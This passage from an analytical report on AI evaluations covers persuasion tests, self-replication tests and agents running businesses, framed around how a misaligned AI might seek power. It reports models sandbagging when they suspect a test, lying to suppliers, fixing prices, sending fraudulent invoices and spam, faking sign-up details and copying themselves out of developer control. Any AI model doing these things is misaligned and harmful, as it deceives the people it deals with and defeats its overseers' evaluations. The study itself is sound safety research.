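| Five tests of rational persuasion | 0.56 | 4 |
| All eight reliable tests | 0.25 | 5 |
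| Three tests of manipulation | 0.03 | 6 |
| Unrelated tables | 0 | 6 |

Rational persuasion here means open argument, while the manipulation tests require the model to trick its listener. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the overall figure only from 0.25 to 0.29. The split between the two groups is less certain because, with only eight methods, it was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other groupings they had tried.

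The tests' rankings agreed mainly on weak models, which tended to place near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the mean correlation between tests was 0.00. Regulators worry most about these models, and a developer could make one look safe or dangerous by choosing which test to use.

### Refusals and MakeMePay

Some of the disagreement arises because models refuse certain tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. When they excluded refusals and empty replies, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

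Refusals can make a model's score on a persuasion test understate its skill. In OpenAI's MakeMePay game, the model plays a con artist who exchanges messages for up to ten rounds with a simulated target who has $100. The score is the average number of dollars the target hands over across 250 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time, so their low scores don't measure how good they would be at fraud. Suppose one model gets $30 from every target, while another refuses nine times in ten but gets the full $100 whenever it plays. The first scores $30 and the second scores $10, even though the second is the better con artist.

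Models can also refuse without saying so. In one test, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it argued for the falsehood, it convinced the listener 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but last or second to last on all three manipulation tests, probably because it often declined to manipulate.

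Refusals in persuasion tests offer limited reassurance about a misaligned AI. A model that won't swindle a stranger when a tester asks might still manipulate someone for a goal of its own, and it could deliberately perform badly if it recognised the test. Developers can better gauge a model's ability by testing it before its final safety training, when it refuses less, but academic researchers usually have only the released version.

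MakeMePay also tests skill at fraud more than skill at winning supporters, since a target who pays because of a false story hasn't become loyal to the con artist.

### The Attempt to Persuade evaluation

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, built a test of whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, and a second model judged whether each reply was an attempt. The statements ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence, and 100 of them were about undermining human control of AI.

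Most of the models tried to persuade the user of almost everything except the most extreme statements, and several attempted many of those too. GPT-4o attempted 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, although it refused all requests for direct help with the same acts. Its developer had apparently trained it to refuse to help with a crime but not to refuse to persuade someone else to commit one.

FAR.AI told the developers about its results, and its progress report, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, describes large reductions in attempts to persuade people on harmful topics in the next versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's improvement didn't last. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics, while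 Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on nearly all of them. Even the two more cautious models refused only 15 to 20 percent of the time on conspiracies and undermining human control. All three models date from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several since.

How often a model attempts persuasion can also change with its settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90 percent of the most harmful topics with brief reasoning and about 25 percent with long reasoning. A single attempt rate therefore describes a model under particular conditions and may not reflect a lasting trait.

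A misaligned AI would start persuading people without being instructed to, so an investigator would look for unprompted attempts. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) measured such attempts by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. After researchers trained it on factual arguments about harmless topics, the model also began trying to persuade people of harmful claims. A company that trained a sales assistant to be more convincing might get a similar side effect. An unprompted attempt is only weak evidence that a model is seeking power, because it could be a habit from training with no goal behind it.

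### Thresholds in company and European rules

Developers use tests like these to decide whether a model is safe to release, but few have a clear threshold for persuasion. OpenAI had one at first. Its original Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, graded models from low to critical in four categories, including persuasion.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't even on the new list of topics for further research. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who thought the change was a mistake and a safety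 researcher who found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

OpenAI is revising the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite followed concerns about the cyber abilities of a model called Astra. When OpenAI rated Astra in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

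OpenAI returns to manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring is a sensible way to catch human propagandists, who have to keep using the product, but it would help less with an AI that persuaded a few officials in the first week after release.

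Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in their most capable models. The EU's binding AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests should define manipulation more broadly, since experimenters can't cause serious harm to find out whether a model is capable of it.

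Google tests its models for manipulation before release, but the results can be hard to interpret. It found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5. There were too few participants to rule out chance, so "no evidence of an increase" was accurate, but a larger study might well have found an increase. A threshold that depends on statistical significance gives developers a reason to run small studies.

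### What a high score says about a persuasion-led bid

A model that does well in persuasion experiments with people can change many of their opinions in one conversation. This makes some persuasion-led bids for power more plausible, especially those that need only a few people to make a quick decision. A high score against simulated listeners is weaker evidence, and a high score for written arguments is weaker still.

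A high score is only weak evidence of which route a misaligned AI would choose. Scores on four of the five tests of rational persuasion clearly correlated with general ability, and one test ranked the models much as tests of knowledge and instruction-following did, with a correlation of 0.90. A model that argues well is therefore probably good at planning and bookkeeping too. If 90 percent of the models capable of a persuasion-led bid for power scored highly, and 70 percent of those capable of a coordination-led bid did too, a high score would favour persuasion by only about 1.3 to 1.

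The tests also leave out most of what a movement needs. Akbulut and colleagues studied conversations between one person and one model, so their results don't show whether supporters would recruit their friends or stay loyal after hearing from critics. No participant gave up more than a few dollars, whereas supporters of a bid for power might have to risk their jobs.

Keeping a following for months may be a different skill from winning one. In this invented example, two models each talk to 5,000 people:

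| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share won over in one conversation | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| Followers at the start | 1,000 | 400 |
| Followers lost each month | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| Followers left after a year | 69 | 216 |

A test that lasts one conversation would rank A far ahead of B, but B would have three times as many followers a year later. Real models may well struggle to keep persuading over a long period. When Kowal and colleagues let conversations run for ten rounds, the models tried to persuade less often as they drifted to other subjects or began agreeing with the user. But those models had been told what to argue for and had no reason of their own to persist. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI might build trust slowly to avoid detection, which their test would miss.

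In a better test, researchers would give a model a group of volunteers and a harmless cause, such as picking up litter, and count how many volunteers still turned up after three months. They could introduce a rival organiser halfway through, or reveal something embarrassing about the model, to see who stayed. They would have to tell the volunteers from the start that an AI might be trying to influence them, which could make them harder to persuade than the public.

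## Tests of organising and of acquiring resources

A coordination-led bid for power depends mainly on organising, which includes earning money, obtaining accounts and computing power, dividing a job into tasks, supervising whoever does them, and recovering when something goes wrong. A model can be good at persuasion but bad at organising. For example, it might talk fifty volunteers into picking up litter and then send them all to the same street. Researchers can test some parts of organising much better than others.

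### Accounts and computing power

The oldest of these tests check whether a model could set itself up outside its developer's control. In 2023 METR, which grew out of the ARC team behind the TaskRabbit test, published a list of twelve tasks, including finding a password in a computer's files, creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a server. Agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest tasks. One of the harder tasks was a phishing attack on a particular person, so the list tested deception as well as technical work.

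The UK AI Security Institute released a larger test, RepliBench, in April 2025. It divides self-copying into four problems: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), copying them to other computers, getting money and computing power, and staying in operation. Its 65 tasks are grouped into 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50 percent in 15 families, or in nine counting only the hardest version of each. It could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent.

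In its headline figures, RepliBench counts a task as solved if a model succeeds in any of ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts would therefore have a 52 percent chance of solving the task (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Nine failed attempts may not matter to an AI filling in a form to rent a server, but they matter more if each attempt involves a different landlord, because any of the nine who refused might report it.

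### Earning money

Andon Labs, the startup whose agents run a shop and a café, began with a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson introduced the simulation in *Vending-Bench* (2025) and noted that acquiring capital and managing resources could be useful for harmful purposes as well as good ones. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model's score is its final bank balance.

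GPT-6 Astra has the highest average of the Vending-Bench scores Andon Labs published in September 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the cost of running three of the models for the whole year, an expense an independent AI would have to pay itself.

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Gain after this cost and the starting $500 |
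|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

In the simulation, all three could easily pay for their own computing, but they were still far from the best possible result. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

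A newer model doesn't always score higher. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model suspected it was in a test and remembered details of the published paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a business it believed was real. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that telling the same model it was in a benchmark cut its rate of cheating on one task from 34 percent to 7 percent.

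Real businesses have been much harder for AI agents than simulated ones. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had three models invent their own businesses and sell to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model ran five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. The models could also create other agents to help. All fifteen businesses lost money.

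| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Fable sold by far the most but spent heavily on advertising. Ranking models by profit over three days favours caution, so it may be a poor guide to which model could build a lasting source of income. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

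The agents differed in how they obtained accounts. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, whereas Fable refused to give a false one. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. As with the persuasion tests, such refusals don't show that a model lacks the ability.

Another group of agents had fewer restrictions but still made no profit. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how a company gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, and running them had cost about $2,800. One had sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Another had collected about 780 jobseekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and a third had been idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

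An AI that can open accounts but can't keep its passwords secret would have trouble holding on to any resources it gained. The mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators built an agent called Cass, gave it a payment card and told it they would delete it unless its online mug shop made a sale by morning. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass sold nothing. Fry then posed as an engineer and talked Cass into revealing its usernames and passwords.

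Results like these can go out of date quickly. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs' help. The early agent gave stock away, turned down good offers and wrongly claimed to have a body. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the company's vending machines more generally, none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to technews (2026) in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. The shop and café that hired staff were still losing money in September 2026.

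### Dividing work and supervising it

Running a vending machine takes very little organising, because the agent does nearly everything itself. Project Vend came closer to testing management in its second phase, when Anthropic added an agent called Seymour Cash to supervise the shopkeeper. Seymour was supposed to impose financial discipline, but it approved far more requests to treat customers generously than it refused.

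The AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a common goal. The first group raised about $2,000 for charity. Later that year the agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. These are useful examples of agents working together, but the goals change and people sometimes help, so the project has no consistent score for comparing models. The agents also had to persuade people to donate or attend as well as divide up the work, so these successes don't separate persuasion from coordination.

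Controlled experiments with teams of agents have mostly tested whether the teams behave safely. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gave twelve tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical or safety goals.

To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, in *Aligning AI Teams*. One task was to write a program that would choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients,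 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if all of them had sepsis.

The teams gave more weight to the budget than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

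Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program, and programmers were less likely than a lone agent to check how the finished program treated patients. When they noticed missed cases, they more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as someone else's job.

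In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one programmer was made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped.

A team of agents can do harm without any of them pursuing a harmful plan, which matters for attribution. An investigator who found that a company's agents had hired someone for dangerous work would need to check whether any agent had been responsible for noticing the danger. A misaligned AI that directed copies of itself might have the same problem if each copy finished its part and none checked the whole. It could presumably fix this by putting one copy in charge of the result.

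### What remains untested

These experiments leave much of a coordination-led bid untested.

| Part of the skill | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Vending-Bench 2 and Make Me a Million-Bench | Real businesses over months |
| Obtaining accounts and computing power | RepliBench | Getting a human ally to obtain them |
| Dividing work | Srinivasan and colleagues' teams | How well the manager divided the job |
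| Supervising people | Project Vend and the AI Village, as examples only | A standard task and score |
| Recovering from failure | Vending-Bench 2 | Failures the designers didn't plan |

The most important gap in these tests is probably supervising people. Copies of a model don't ask for more money or stop answering messages, as hired strangers might, so a test with a team of agents is only a partial substitute. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges being very uncertain even about how agents will interact on a large scale.

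### Whether the tests measure something other than persuasion

Selling and negotiating use both coordination and persuasion skills. Andon Labs found that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 kept working steadily all year and got good prices, either by haggling or by finding better suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. A model that is good at this kind of deception may also be good at persuading people of other things.

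Vending-Bench Arena, the version with several machines in one place, mixes coordination and persuasion in another way. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in all six of its games. To form such an agreement, a model has to find partners, settle terms and convince rivals that it will keep its promise. A count of agreements would also partly measure willingness to collude, since Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

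*AutoVend* (2026), a simulation with vending machines at several sites, measures parts of the operation separately rather than combining them in a single profit figure. It also examines how performance changes as the business grows. Its scores could help show whether a model fails because it buys badly or because it can't manage many sites at once.

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with abilities such as intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a "construct", meaning something that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Two kinds of evidence help to show that a group of tests measures the right one:

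- Convergent validity means that tests of the same skill agree. Two tests of organising should rank models in roughly the same order.
- Discriminant validity means that tests of different skills agree less. A test of organising should agree more with another test of organising than with a test of persuasion.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which scores for distinct abilities should be uncorrelated. That seems too strict here. Organising and persuasion both require a model to understand instructions and remember what people have told it, so a very weak model will do badly at both. Researchers therefore need to remove the effect of general ability before comparing the test scores.

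They can do this with a partial correlation. If *r* is the correlation between two tests, and *a* and *b* are each test's correlation with general ability, what remains is

(*r* − *a* × *b*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared several persuasion tests, including one in which the model argues for an opinion and another in which it encourages a simulated person to eat less meat. The correlation between these two tests was 0.56, but their correlations with general ability were 0.90 and 0.63. Controlling for general ability with the formula gives a correlation of about −0.02, so general ability could explain all of their apparent agreement. Across the eight reliable tests, controlling for general ability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

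Tests of other abilities have similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models. Scores on tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as scores on tests of the same ability. Scores on tests with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more than scores on tests of the same concept. One measure of social bias produced a ranking of the models that was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

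Neither study can show whether organising and persuasion are separate skills. Desai and colleagues excluded tasks that took more than one exchange, which rules out running a business, and Dementaviciute and colleagues compared only persuasion tests. One small hint that the skills differ is that Claude Fable 5.1, which did very well on tests of open argument, made only $5,422 on Vending-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619. But two models are far too few to establish a pattern. Even with fifteen models, if the true correlation were zero, the measured correlation would typically be about 0.27 above or below zero by chance.

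### A proposed two-by-two experiment

Researchers could learn more from a few models by changing one difficulty at a time. The experiment below is a proposal with invented scores.

In this experiment, a model has to map streets for wheelchair users by asking people to record steps and broken kerbs. The experiment varies whether the helpers already want to take part or think the project is a waste of time, in which case the model must persuade them. It also varies the size of the job, which is either one street, needing one person, or twelve streets, needing twelve people and one combined map.

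The researchers pay everyone the same whether or not they map anything, and don't let the model offer more. Otherwise it could hire the unwilling helpers without changing their minds. The score is the percentage of streets mapped correctly.

| | One helper | Twelve helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Already willing | Model A: 95, Model B: 95 | Model A: 38, Model B: 86 |
| Must be won over | Model A: 76, Model B: 33 | Model A: 30, Model B: 30 |

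The easiest job, with one willing helper, checks general ability. Both models score 95, so both can explain a simple task and record the result. With one unwilling helper, A's score falls by a fifth and B's by almost two-thirds, so A is the better persuader. With twelve willing helpers, A's score falls by 60 percent and B's by only about a tenth. A might have sent two people to the same street, or failed to notice that someone had stopped replying.

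Both models score 30 on the hardest job, which is the one most like starting a political movement. A wins most people over but then wastes their work, while B uses its helpers well but has too few. From this job alone, a tester would wrongly conclude that the two models had the same skills.

These figures assume that the two difficulties multiply. For A, that gives 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 30 percent. In practice, B might score more than 30 percent by asking the few people it had persuaded to map extra streets, which would show that good organisation can partly make up for weak persuasion.

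The experiment could be fairly small if the differences were this large. By the same kind of calculation used for opinion polls, researchers would need about 17 unwilling helpers per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 76 and 33, and at most 12 teams per model to detect the gap between 38 and 86. If the true scores were 50 and 40, they would need almost 400 teams per model.

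Every job should use the same messaging system and allow enough time, so that a difference in format doesn't look like a difference in skill. Researchers should repeat the experiment with another project, such as a clothes swap, and with simulated helpers. If the scores measure two separate skills, a model's persuasion scores in the two projects should agree more with each other than with its organising scores, and its organising scores should likewise agree more with each other than with its persuasion scores.

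Even then, someone who will spend an afternoon mapping a street may not sign a lease for a stranger. The experiment also leaves out earning the money and choosing a worthwhile project.

GPT-6 Astra's high score on Vending-Bench 2 shows ability, but it is no evidence that the model aims to acquire money for itself. A model may also act differently if it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

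A model's results could still help an investigator who already suspected it of a bid for power. If 80 percent of models making coordination-led bids scored like B, compared with 30 percent of those making persuasion-led bids, a score like B's would favour coordination by about 2.7 to 1. That ratio would be smaller if misaligned AI systems could easily get help with the skill they lacked, for instance by having another model write their speeches or manage their workers.
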